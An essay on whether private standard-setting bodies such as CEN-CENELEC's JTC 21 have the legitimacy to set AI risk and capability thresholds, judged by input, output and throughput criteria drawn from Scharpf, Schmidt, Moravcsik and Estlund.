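# Input, output and throughput legitimacy as criteria for judging private bodies that set AI risk thresholds

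## Input, output and throughput legitimacy: definitions and origins

Input, output and throughput legitimacy are three criteria that political scientists use to judge whether a body has the right to make rules for other people. Input legitimacy comes from giving the people affected a say in decisions. Output legitimacy comes from rules that solve those people's problems. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process in between, which depends on how competently and accountably the rule-makers work and how far outsiders can see and influence what they do. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, separated input from output in 1970. Vivien Schmidt, a scholar of the European Union at Boston University, developed throughput as a third criterion from 2010 onwards. Both wrote about governments, mostly the EU.

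An AI system might help a person with no training to make a biological weapon. No test can show that the chance of this is zero, so somebody has to decide how much risk of mass harm is too much. That could be a parliament, a regulator, or a private committee of engineers and company staff whom no voter chose. Input, output and throughput legitimacy are criteria for judging whether such a committee has the right to make that decision.

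A private standard-setter is a body outside the state that writes technical rules for others to follow. Two examples are CEN and CENELEC, European standards organisations whose joint committee, JTC 21, writes standards to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. JTC 21 is the main documented case of a private body making rules of this kind. Its current mandate covers what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that assesses a person's creditworthiness. The mandate does not include setting limits on catastrophic risk, so JTC 21's record is relevant to such limits only by analogy.

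Those limits come in two forms. A risk threshold is a level of risk, stated as probability and severity of harm, above which the rule-maker treats a system as unacceptable. *La légitimité de la standardisation de l’équité par le Règlement (UE)* (De Cooman, 2025) points out that the AI Act defines risk in the same two terms. A hypothetical risk threshold would forbid any AI system from adding more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold is a level of measured model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might have to restrict access to a model once tests show that it can guide a novice through producing a known pathogen.

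### Having the right to decide and seeming to have it

Normative legitimacy is a body's right to make rules that others have reason to follow. Perceived legitimacy, which political scientists usually call empirical legitimacy, is a given audience's belief that the body has that right. A body can have one without the other. If every large AI company trusts a standards committee because company staff fill its seats, the committee has high perceived legitimacy among those companies, but its normative legitimacy depends on whether everyone who will live with the risk has good reason to accept its rules. Conversely, a court with a sound constitutional basis has normative legitimacy even if half the country distrusts it.

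Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, ties both notions to a practical function. Any political system has to get people to accept decisions that go against their interests or preferences. He describes two ways of doing this: control and punishment, or a widely shared belief that people ought to comply. Without that belief, a government needs extensive and very expensive surveillance of behaviour, and perhaps repression as well. On this account, normative argument concerns whether people should obey when disobeying would benefit them and have few drawbacks.

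An AI developer is in that position when its staff find a dangerous result in a test that nobody else has seen. The company can report the result and accept a delay, or keep quiet. A threshold works here only if someone is watching or the company thinks it has a duty to obey the committee.

Perceived legitimacy is hard to measure. Scharpf warns that what people say in surveys is a poor guide to what they do, and that people who comply may simply fear the penalty. Companies' compliance with a threshold would therefore be weak evidence that they accept the committee's authority, at least if the law would punish them for disobeying. It would be no evidence of what the public believes. In a later chapter, Scharpf calls legitimacy a relational concept rather than a fixed characteristic of a polity. Similarly, a committee can have the right to make one decision for one group of people but not a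 different decision, or the same decision for a different group.

Some rules also need more justification than others. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, holds that the need grows with the importance of the interests and preferences that the rule may violate, so interference with life, liberty or property calls for stronger arguments than a measure that does little harm. According to Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* ("concepts of legitimation beyond the nation state"), the need is lowest for problems of pure coordination. Drivers, for example, need to keep to the same side of the road, but it hardly matters which, and many technical norms are like this. The need rises when everybody wants a rule but the available rules favour different people, as between manufacturers and consumers. It is highest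 when one group can gain only at another's expense, as in Scharpf's example of military conscription confined to young men.

Standard-setters earned much of their standing from work near the bottom of that scale, on things like plugs and screw threads. A limit on catastrophic risk belongs far higher because it concerns life, which comes first in the ranking of protected interests that Scharpf takes from criminal law and the law of damages. The people who profit from a new AI system also may not be the people who die if it goes wrong. Engineers' long record of setting plug dimensions without complaint is therefore poor evidence that they are entitled to set limits on catastrophic risk.

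### Government by the people and for the people

The terms "input" and "output" come from systems theory. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) traces them to David Easton, who in 1965 described a political system as taking in citizens' demands and support and producing decisions and actions. Scharpf turned this description into two standards for judging democracies. He returned to them in *Governing in Europe* (1999), where he argued that European legal and economic integration was weakening national governments' capacity to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy.

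Scharpf (1998) gives the reasons behind the two standards most plainly in a working paper, *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*. He starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people and for the people, and asks why it should give anyone a moral duty to obey. He finds two separate answers in it.

Input legitimacy rests on government "by the people", meaning that binding decisions should come from the authentic preferences of the community they bind. People then have reason to comply because they have, in a sense, made the law themselves rather than had it imposed on them from outside.

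Output legitimacy, in Scharpf's scheme, is government "for the people", meaning that binding decisions should serve the community's common interest. People have reason to comply because a government with real powers can deal with problems that they cannot solve alone, through the market or by voluntary cooperation, and so gives them more control over their shared fate. Such a government must be effective, but it must also be unable to turn its powers against minorities or use them to enrich office-holders. Scharpf therefore counts individual rights, independent courts, and checks and balances as output institutions, which makes his concept broader than the everyday question of whether a policy works.

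Both answers treat "the people" as if they were one person, but real people disagree. A community can insist on consensus, which provides strong input legitimacy because people have no grounds to object to what they consented to. However, the search for agreement may block every effective solution. If the community lets the majority decide instead, it has to explain why the outvoted should accept the decision.

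Scharpf argues that an outvoted minority should accept the majority's decisions only where the majority counts the minority's welfare among its own aims. That requires a shared identity strong enough for the losers to trust the winners. He borrows a thought experiment from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, in which Germany absorbs Denmark and tells the Danes not to worry because they will have full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would still not regard the majority's decisions as their own. A majority vote confers authority only in a group whose members already accept that they belong together, and Scharpf concluded that the EU was not yet such a group.

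In the 1998 paper, Scharpf says that input and output arguments both need a shared identity. Output arguments need it to establish whose common interest is at stake. The requirement is more demanding for input arguments, and in the 2004 paper he calls it their Achilles heel beyond the nation state. Output arguments can still be used there, within limits.

Scharpf derives these limits in the same 2004 paper. If a policy leaves nobody worse off and at least some people better off, which economists call a Pareto improvement, an output argument can appeal to each person's own interests, properly understood, even if the gains are very unequal. If the policy leaves some people worse off for the benefit of the rest, one can still approve of it when the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, a test that Scharpf credits to the economist Nicholas Kaldor. But if nobody actually pays the compensation,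 Scharpf finds no argument from individual interests for why the losers should accept this test. He concludes that only the citizens can agree to such sacrifices, so the justification has to come from the input side. This severely restricts output arguments, because by his own count such sacrifices include redistribution, conscription, and most rules on environmental and consumer protection.

Scharpf's argument appears to apply to a committee that tolerates a small chance of mass death for the sake of cheaper medicines or faster research. But if the benefits spread widely and the added risk to each person is tiny, everybody may be better off in expectation, and the threshold starts to look like a Pareto improvement. Whether that holds depends on who gets the benefits and how well anybody can estimate the risk. If it does not hold, Scharpf's argument implies that technical excellence alone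 cannot give a committee the right to set the threshold.

### Throughput: the process in between

Easton had largely left out what happens inside the political system, and Schmidt set out to describe it. In a working paper also titled *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) credited a few scholars, mostly from Germany and neighbouring countries, with earlier use of "throughput". Among them was Dingwerth, who had applied it to private governance in 2007. She extended Lincoln's "of the people, by the people, for the people" with governing *with* the people, by which she meant consulting organised groups during policymaking. The working paper listed four qualities of a good process: efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness. The 2013 article has five, replacing efficiency with efficacy and listing inclusiveness separately.

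The later essay *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) gives the clearest definitions of the five criteria for throughput legitimacy. Efficacy means that a body makes and carries out decisions efficiently and competently, whatever their results. Accountability means that it must explain and justify its decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Transparency means that outsiders can find out what it decided and how. Inclusiveness means that it involves the interested groups in a balanced way. Openness means that it is willing to deal with any group that wants a say.

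Efficacy concerns how well a process runs and is easy to confuse with output, which concerns how well the resulting policy works. Schmidt notes that a policy can work even if the process behind it was slow and badly run, and can fail even if the process was smooth. Efficacy also differs from the other throughput criteria because it is more a technical standard than a moral one, and Schmidt and Wood (2019) leave it aside for that reason in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*.

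People use the word "accountability" for two different relations. Politicians answer to voters for what they promised and delivered, while officials and experts answer to an oversight body for how they did their job. Only the second relation belongs to throughput. Accountability also requires somebody to examine published information and be able to act on it, so publication alone is not enough. Schmidt's example is the European Central Bank, which explains its decisions to the European Parliament and hears members' concerns but has no obligation to heed them. A standards committee that answers every letter but is free to ignore what the letters say would be in a similar position.

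Schmidt ranks throughput legitimacy below input and output legitimacy because she thinks even an excellent process cannot make up for missing participation or bad results. Some critics question whether throughput legitimacy has normative foundations of its own.

### Where one criterion stops and the next begins

In 2010 Schmidt conceded that the borders between the criteria can look "a bit fuzzy", since a civil society group pressing its case may count as input, as throughput, or even as output if its recommendation becomes policy. The 2019 essay treats it as an input matter whether a group faithfully represents the people it claims to speak for, and as a throughput matter whether the various groups have fair access to the process. Schmidt places standard-setting committees on the throughput side, reasoning that their members are there for technical knowledge or to balance the views in the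 room, not to represent political interests.

Treating the distribution of seats as a point of procedure suits a committee that fills in technical detail under a policy that elected politicians have already chosen. It is much less suitable for a committee that fixes an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. If no parliament has set that level, the committee's seats and votes may be the only way for the preferences of the people at risk to influence the decision. Classifying seats as procedure would then leave nothing to assess under the input criterion. De Cooman, writing about standards for the AI Act, likewise discusses the equal representation and balancing of interests under input legitimacy.

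For private bodies that set thresholds, it is better to divide inclusiveness and openness, which Schmidt places under throughput, between input and throughput. Membership, seats and voting rights belong to input, while the handling of outsiders' comments during drafting belongs to throughput. Input then covers who has a voice or a vote and for whom they speak. Throughput covers how the members do the work and who checks it, and output covers what the rule achieves.

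A hypothetical committee has thirty members, twenty-four of them from AI companies, and a public health association has a seat but no vote. These facts concern input legitimacy. The committee keeps its minutes secret and never replies to the association's written objections, which is a failure of throughput. Two years later, a model cleared under the committee's threshold contributes to the kind of harm the threshold was meant to prevent, which counts against output. Some facts bear on more than one criterion. If the companies hold most of the votes and also run the tests that decide whether their own models pass, the votes count under input and the self-testing under throughput. Separating the two prevents an assessor from marking the committee down twice for the same defect.

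### From states to private bodies

Scholars have applied the criteria to governance beyond the state for some time. Schmidt and Wood list studies of cross-border private governance, internet infrastructure and global nanotechnology standards. Several scholars, including De Cooman, have applied all three criteria to the standards for the AI Act.

Still, a criterion made for governments can mislead when applied to another kind of body, as Scharpf warned about the EU. The EU lacks much that a democratic state has, so critics who compare the two institution by institution will always find it deficient. Scharpf complained that the debate ignored "functional equivalence", the possibility that different institutions can do the same job. He proposed looking at whose compliance the EU depends on. National governments and courts carry out nearly all European law, so he described the EU as a government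 of governments and judged it mainly by member states' reasons to comply.

A private body that sets AI risk thresholds needs AI developers to comply, but its decisions put at stake the lives of nearly everyone else. In Lincoln's formula, the same people govern, obey and benefit, so the single word "legitimacy" can cover all three roles. With a private body, these are different groups, and good reasons for developers to comply do not by themselves give the public reason to accept the risk that remains.

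The most obvious gap is that a private committee has no electorate. Democracies also delegate large decisions to unelected experts, for instance in central banks and regulatory agencies. As Scharpf points out, these bodies usually work under a law that states their purpose, and an ordinary parliamentary majority can reverse their choices or end their independence. A private committee is not subject to these controls unless legislation creates them. Elections to the committee could substitute for an electorate's control, and a legislature with the practical power to overrule the threshold would also partly do so.

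Private bodies that set AI risk thresholds have no fixed territory either. Scharpf saw this problem in the 1990s, when the German central bank set interest rates that could put people out of work in France, where nobody had authorised the choice. An AI-assisted epidemic would cross borders more readily than the effects of interest rates do. The people a threshold exposes to risk are not a community with a shared identity, so by Scharpf's reasoning a committee's majority vote cannot bind them as a vote in a national parliament binds citizens.

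The members of a private body, unlike the citizens of a state, can also leave. Scharpf's model of negotiations between countries shows how this can limit what they agree on. Three countries need a common solution and each has a veto. On a scale where the present situation is 0, their preferred solutions lie at 1, 3 and 5, and each country's loss is its distance from the solution it prefers. If they do nothing, their total loss is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The solution at 3 is best for the group, with a total loss of 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. But the first country refuses it, because its loss would be 2, compared with 1 if they did nothing. All three will accept the solution at 1, with a total loss of 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. They can reach the better solution only if the other two compensate the first country, say with one unit each.

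Suppose the countries were instead three AI developers choosing how strict a safety threshold should be, and each could walk out rather than veto. The least willing company would set the level unless the others compensated it for agreeing or the law stopped it from leaving.

This model includes only the participants' losses. Scharpf observes that private associations, such as unions and professional bodies, have limited power over their members and depend on voluntary compliance or the backing of state law. Their members have at least agreed to join, whereas people exposed to a laboratory's risks, whether they live nearby or on the other side of the world, have not agreed to those risks and cannot opt out of them.

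## Establishing what the body decides and what gives its decision force

Before applying any of the three criteria, an assessor needs to know what a private body has decided and why a developer would comply. Neither is obvious from a document's title. A committee can set a limit on catastrophic risk while believing it is only designing a test, and a standard with no legal effect can gain it within a few months.

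### Four things a body can decide

A body that writes rules about dangerous AI may set standards for vocabulary and documentation, a test method, a capability threshold or a risk threshold. The rules below are invented examples, all concerning a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon.

| What the body fixes | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and documentation | A "novice" is a person with no university training in biology. Developers must keep a record of every test for biological risk. |
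| Test method | Two groups of novices attempt the same harmless laboratory procedure, one group with the model and the other with only a search engine. |
| Capability threshold | If the success rate with the model is more than double the rate without it, the developer must restrict access. |
| Risk threshold | No model may add more than one chance in 10,000 per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. |

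Only the risk threshold explicitly sets how much danger is acceptable, but a committee can also decide this implicitly by choosing a pass mark.

Suppose the committee adopts the capability threshold in the table and never discusses risk. The most dangerous model that passes exactly doubles the success rate. Estimating the resulting risk to the public requires numbers that are not in the rule. Say that 50 novices a year seriously try to make such a weapon, that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding without help, and that a model which doubles success in the laboratory test also doubles it in real life. If a successful attempt kills a thousand people, the model adds a 50 × 1/100,000, or one-in-2,000, chance per year of a thousand deaths. If the committee had instead allowed models to multiply the success rate by ten, the added chance would be 50 × 9/100,000, or about one in 220 per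 year.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but under these assumptions, choosing "tenfold" over "double" multiplies the added risk by nine whatever the numbers are. Both results exceed the one-in-10,000 limit in the last row of the table. A committee that started from the pass mark could therefore approve models it would have rejected if it had started from a risk limit.

A trial's statistical design can matter as much as the pass mark. Suppose a rule clears a model if the trial finds no statistically significant increase in novices' success. With ten novices in each group, one succeeds without the model and four succeed with it. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the model passes even though it quadrupled the success rate. With the same proportions and a hundred novices in each group, it would easily fail.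 A committee that permits small trials therefore loosens the threshold, even if it doesn't intend to.

The committee could instead put the burden of proof on the developer and clear a model only if the trial shows that the success rate is below some limit. Small trials would then count against the developer, because even if none of twenty novices succeeds with the model's help, the true success rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

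Many other details that look like laboratory routine have similar effects, such as how long the novices get and whether the testers switch off the model's safeguards. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so whoever writes a test must also define how much variation between runs is acceptable. That definition may determine whether a model passes if it refuses a dangerous request nine times in ten.

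How a standard defines risk can move the threshold. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, treats risk as operational risk, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer could manage its operational risks very well without counting deaths that cost the company nothing. Members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that the committee's representatives had found the ISO definition insufficient for the Act.

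An assessor can uncover a hidden threshold by taking the most dangerous model that could pass under the rule and estimating the harm it could do. If the committee has never made that estimate, it has still accepted some level of risk without knowing what the level is.

### Why developers comply

A developer may follow a rule by free choice, for example by running a published test because it finds the test useful and dropping it when a better one appears. Market pressure is stronger. If large customers or insurers refuse to deal with companies that have not passed the test, a developer that declines to take it loses those customers or insurers, which usually affects a small company more than a large one. In neither case has an official ordered the developer to comply.

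Governments can add force to a private body's decisions in two ways, which Hennessy and Mügge call delegation and orchestration. In delegation, a government grants the body authority on conditions and can take it back. In orchestration, the government enlists a body that already has authority, and can only persuade it, pay it or threaten to stop cooperating. A 2012 EU regulation gives CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which works mainly on telecommunications, the exclusive right to write harmonised standards. The EU also relies on the work of the international bodies ISO and IEC, but they would carry on if it withdrew its recognition, though Hennessy and Mügge expect that their credibility would suffer.

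The source of the force behind a body's decisions matters to its legitimacy because it determines who can take that force away. If a parliament or government has delegated the authority, voters have at least some indirect control over the body. But no single party can withdraw force that comes from insurers and customers, and the people at risk may have no one to complain to.

Real cases mix delegation and orchestration, so Hennessy and Mügge place the two on a continuum. CEN and CENELEC are private associations that mostly have their own funds and staff. Once they accept a request for standards, the European Commission has no formal power over their internal decisions or over what they write, but it has a good deal of informal influence. Commission officials have followed JTC 21's work more closely than usual, and the Commission chose to assess the finished AI standards itself, a job it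 ordinarily gives to outside consultants.

One episode shows how hard it can be to tell who is in charge. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of its most delayed drafts. Hennessy and Mügge call these measures unprecedented. They argue that if the European Commission had pressed for them, it would have come close to taking over the committee's authority, but they do not establish that it did. Their account of behind-the-scenes relations rests partly on ten off-the-record interviews, which other researchers cannot check. The Commission acknowledged, in reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays. This is some evidence of pressure, but it does not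 show whose idea the drafting group was. If a public sponsor pushes a private committee towards a result, the sponsor should share the responsibility for justifying it.

### How demands rise with force and stakes

A body should have a stronger case for its right to make a rule when the rule has more force, when the harm it governs is more severe and harder to reverse, and when people are less able to avoid its consequences.

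A rule's force matters because a developer that is free to ignore the rule needs no reason to accept it beyond finding it useful. Severity matters because, as Scharpf argued, interference with life needs stronger arguments than a minor inconvenience. Irreversibility matters because it takes away the chance to learn from mistakes. If a plug standard turns out to allow overheating, the committee can revise it and manufacturers can recall the plugs. When a biological threshold first proves too lax during an epidemic, revising it comes too late to prevent the harm, so a committee setting such a threshold cannot ask the public to trust it now and judge it by results later.

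How hard it is to leave has to be assessed separately for developers and for the public. A developer might abandon a standard, or move to a country that does not use it, while the people the threshold is meant to protect cannot opt out of the risk.

EU law already ties some demands for disclosure to a document's legal effects. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, because their legal effects make them part of EU law. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepts this for standards cited in the Official Journal, but argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effects and that the judgment does not open them to the public.

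The Commission's position is consistent, but it shows the problem with basing demands only on the force a text has today. By the time a text is cited, the committee has already made its choices. If a text is likely to acquire legal effect, the people affected have the strongest interest in the process while they can still change the outcome. The European Ombudsman's office seems to share that concern about timing, because its November 2026 announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, concerns how the standards are developed as well as what happens to finished texts.

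A standards body could respond that it owes nobody a justification because its standards are voluntary. This argument has some merit. A developer that adopts a voluntary threshold binds only itself, and if the alternative is no threshold, even a lax one is unlikely to leave the public less safe. Demanding balanced voting from every group of engineers that publishes a test would also be a bad idea, because many would stop publishing.

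But comparing a lax voluntary threshold with no threshold at all is often a mistake, because the threshold can change what others do. Legislators may put off a stricter law because the industry seems to have dealt with the problem. Hospitals or government departments may buy a model because it passed, taking the result as proof of safety. The public can then be worse off than if nobody had written the threshold.

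The reply therefore works for documents that nobody outside the company relies on. Whoever writes such a document owes readers an honest account of what the test measures, and not much more. The reply fails once other people start basing decisions on the document, even if it is still legally optional.

Legitimacy standards could also be so demanding that no body meets them. Each developer would then choose its own threshold, which is harder to justify than a committee's. So if a committee falls short, that is a reason to reform it or put it under public control, but only sometimes a reason to do without it.

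### JTC 21's decisions and their legal effect

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that its request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the AI Act. The request itself, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), also includes Article 9. The omission matters because Article 9 deals with risk management and is the closest of these provisions to a risk threshold. The request covers only high-risk AI systems.

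It lists ten areas of work. Some, such as record-keeping and information for users, are mostly documentation. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity call for test methods and possibly pass marks. The others are risk management, data quality, human oversight, quality management, and procedures for checking that a system conforms to the law.

The Commission instructed the two organisations to use the Act's definition of risk. It also wanted standards that keep high-risk systems from posing "unacceptable risks" to important public interests. It gave no figure for what is unacceptable, and the passage on risk management includes no request for JTC 21 to supply one.

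So somebody else has to choose the level. On accuracy, the Commission wanted standards under which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels, but it also asked for defined levels for particular kinds of system where justified. Bisconti and Galisai think a general AI standard cannot do much more than this, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would have general standards set out methods and evidence, and leave thresholds to sector-specific standards.

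On that model, JTC 21 mainly decides who will set the threshold and what evidence they must keep. This decision is still significant because the Commission asked for procedures that cover both outside assessment and self-assessment by the provider. Under self-assessment, a company may choose the level its system has to reach and then check that the system has reached it.

JTC 21 comes closer to setting limits of its own in its work on bias, which includes standards on measuring and managing bias in AI systems. Hennessy and Mügge ask how much remaining bias is acceptable, which they regard as an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. If the committee put a pass mark in a bias standard, it would still be answering that question, much as whoever sets the pass mark in the biological example decides how many attacks are tolerable.

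JTC 21's work gets its force from delegation, but only some of its documents could gain legal effect. By November 2025 the committee had published or was developing 40 standards, and it intended 31 of them to become harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline of 31 August 2025 and then aimed for the last quarter of 2026. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027.

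The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, adopted it on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*). For the next three months, a company that followed it gained no presumption of conformity. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). Providers that implement the standard are now presumed to meet Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). This legal effect came from the Commission's decision to cite the standard.

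EN 18286 is therefore good evidence of how a private text acquires public force. It is much weaker evidence of how a private body would handle a limit on catastrophic risk, because it governs a company's quality management procedures and does not set a tolerable level of danger.

### Standards for systemic risk as of late 2026

The AI Act has a separate category for the models most relevant to catastrophic risk. It calls them general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning very capable models that could cause large-scale harm. None of the ten areas in the Commission's request covers them. The May 2026 version of the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the standards under development as specific to high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models instead have a code of practice, which the Commission has endorsed and calls voluntary. Following it does not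 give them a presumption of conformity.

The Commission is still developing guidance on systemic risk, but through the code. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the code's commitment about responsibility within a company. Under this commitment, a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, for owning it, for support and monitoring, and for assurance. Assigning these roles within the company would help to enforce a risk threshold if there were one.

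It is less clear what international bodies are doing. Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards that ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee had published or was developing in November 2025, on subjects from terminology to ethics and governance. ETSI had 56, mostly on telecommunications, networks and cybersecurity. Neither description mentions limits on catastrophic risk, but categories this broad could include a project on them, and someone could have started one in the year since the count.

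The Commission has also proposed changes that could open new routes to legal force. Under its October 2026 plan to revise the EU's standardisation rules, companies could use some interim results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is complete, as Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports. Companies could also make wider use of technical specifications from outside the official European system. Other standards organisations could contribute to technical work on urgent or highly specialised needs, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice*.

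The European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree to these changes, and the reports do not connect them with systemic risk. But testing for biological or cyber capabilities is highly specialised technical work. If the changes become law and the EU later wants standards in this field, a specification written by a small private group might gain force without having been developed from the start in a committee like JTC 21. An assessor would then have to examine both the group that wrote it and the body that adopted it.

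### Judging the organisation, and trusting the word "voluntary"

Whether CEN-CENELEC or ISO is legitimate depends on which of its activities is being judged. CEN and CENELEC have about 19,000 standards, and only around a fifth of them are harmonised standards that support EU legislation. Even documents about the same AI rules can differ in legal effect. BSI, the British standards body, lists a planned guide to JTC 21's AI Act standards with a warning that the guide will not lead to a presumption of conformity. A committee dominated by companies might be entitled to write that guide but not to set a limit on mass deaths.

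Clauses within a single document can differ in force. The Commission requires each harmonised standard to distinguish the clauses necessary for legal compliance from the rest, and to match the necessary ones to the Act in an annex. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An assessor looking for a hidden threshold should start with the clauses that use "shall" and appear in the annex, because a pass mark there has far more effect than the same number in a recommendation.

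Harmonised standards are voluntary in that a provider may prove its compliance another way, but it must then defend its own method "line by line", as Bisconti and Galisai put it. If the provider follows a cited standard, the burden shifts to the authorities, who must show that it does not comply. Most companies will probably choose the standard, especially those that cannot afford a long argument with a regulator. Demand for harmonised standards exists largely because public law gives their users this advantage, although the Commission describes standardisation as private and "market driven".

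The code of practice for general-purpose models is similarly voluntary. A developer may decline to follow it but remains subject to the Act. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on such models since 2 August 2026, and later that month it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. Some of these requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluation of models. The Commission can fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, whether or not the developer has signed the code.

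## Separating expert questions from judgements about acceptable risk

Setting a limit on catastrophic risk requires estimating how likely a harm is and then judging how much of that risk people should have to accept. Training in biology or machine learning helps with the estimate, but it is much less clear that it entitles anyone to make the judgement. This matters a great deal for private technical bodies, whose main credential is usually their members' expertise.

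### The case for letting experts decide

Moravcsik's *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002) defends the EU against the charge that it is undemocratic, mainly on the grounds that democracies commonly delegate decisions to unelected experts. EU officials have the most independence in areas such as central banking, constitutional law and technical administration, and Moravcsik observed that national governments also shield these areas from everyday politics.

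Moravcsik gives several reasons for delegating decisions to unelected bodies. Most citizens don't have time to follow monetary policy or drug approval well enough to judge it soundly, so a specialised body can decide more competently and efficiently. A constitutional court can protect a minority that the majority would willingly sacrifice. An unelected body may also represent the majority better than a parliament does, because open politics tends to favour small groups with a lot at stake, such as an industry that wants protection from imports, over a large public in which each person loses only a little.

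Each of these reasons could apply to dangerous AI. Few people can tell whether a laboratory trial accurately measures how much a model would help a bioterrorist. People in other countries have no vote on a limit that protects them, so they might do better with an impartial body than with a foreign parliament. An AI company also has far more to gain from a lax limit than any one citizen has from a strict one.

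Insulation can also help a government keep its promises. Moravcsik traces most insulated bodies to an earlier bargain that somebody had to carry out impartially. For example, a government may want low interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to its successor, so it gives the decision to a central bank. A government could feel similar pressure to waive a safety limit for a national AI company.

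Another benefit of standards, according to *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Rebecca Schmidt, 2025), is that lawmakers can keep the law general and leave the details to more agile bodies. JTC 21's missed deadlines suggest that these bodies can also be slow.

The precedent is weaker for a private committee, which usually lacks the parliamentary controls that Scharpf described for central banks. Moravcsik also relied on the fact that voters seldom care about the matters the EU handles, but they would probably care how many deaths a committee was prepared to risk on their behalf. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist on whom Moravcsik draws, defended independent regulators mainly for policies that can benefit everybody, and left redistribution to elected politicians. Scharpf set a similar limit on output arguments. Moravcsik's point about small groups can also count against a committee, because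 insulation from voters corrects a bias towards industry only if the committee is insulated from industry too.

A defender of delegation also has to say what it is for. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni argue in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the European Union* that the case for taking decisions away from parliaments rests on the consequences, so it depends on some idea of the public interest. Few people object to broad statements of that interest, but they disagree about trade-offs. Nearly everybody wants to prevent engineered epidemics, but people disagree about how long they would let a cancer drug be delayed to make one less likely. Expertise in biology does not settle such questions. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni doubt that opinion polls could either, because somebody must first decide whose opinions count and when individual rights should override them.

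### Knowing better and having the right to rule

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, thinks that even if a committee knows best, others are not therefore obliged to obey it. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument he opposes: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that only a few people know them. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead disputes the claim that those who know the answers should rule.

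Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he accepts that voting on a life-and-death medical decision would be stupid, but points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon who correctly believes that you need an operation still may not force you to have it. Hardly anyone has consented to be governed by a standards committee, and most of the people at risk from a dangerous model will never have heard of the committee that cleared it.

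Estlund asks that a justification be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude, for example, the view that one's own race should rule others. He does not ask for everybody's actual agreement, which would let any fanatic veto any government. Somebody with a qualified point of view can still doubt that a particular group are the experts, and that doubt prevents the group's expertise from giving it authority, even if they really are experts. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applied this to the idea that economists should have extra votes because they know best. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, so nobody can expect all citizens to accept their rule on that ground.

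A committee of AI engineers would face similar doubts. A reasonable person might accept that its members understand language models but still question whether they know how many people would try to release a pathogen. Under Estlund's test, that doubt counts even if it is mistaken.

The test may seem too strict, since reasonable people also doubt the competence of voters. Estlund answers that democracy has authority in much the same way as a jury trial. A jailer must respect a verdict even when the jury got it wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the truth more often than chance would, and partly because people who disagree about who is wise can still see the value of the procedure. A coin toss would be just as fair but would lack that authority. Democracy may not be the most accurate procedure, but Estlund thinks it is the most accurate one that all qualified points of view could accept.

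Estlund's argument leaves room for expert bodies. A parliament can create one, and citizens can accept the parliament's decision to use it even if they would never accept that its members are wiser than they are. But the argument does count against a private body that claims its members' knowledge is enough reason for others to obey it.

### How much evidence is enough

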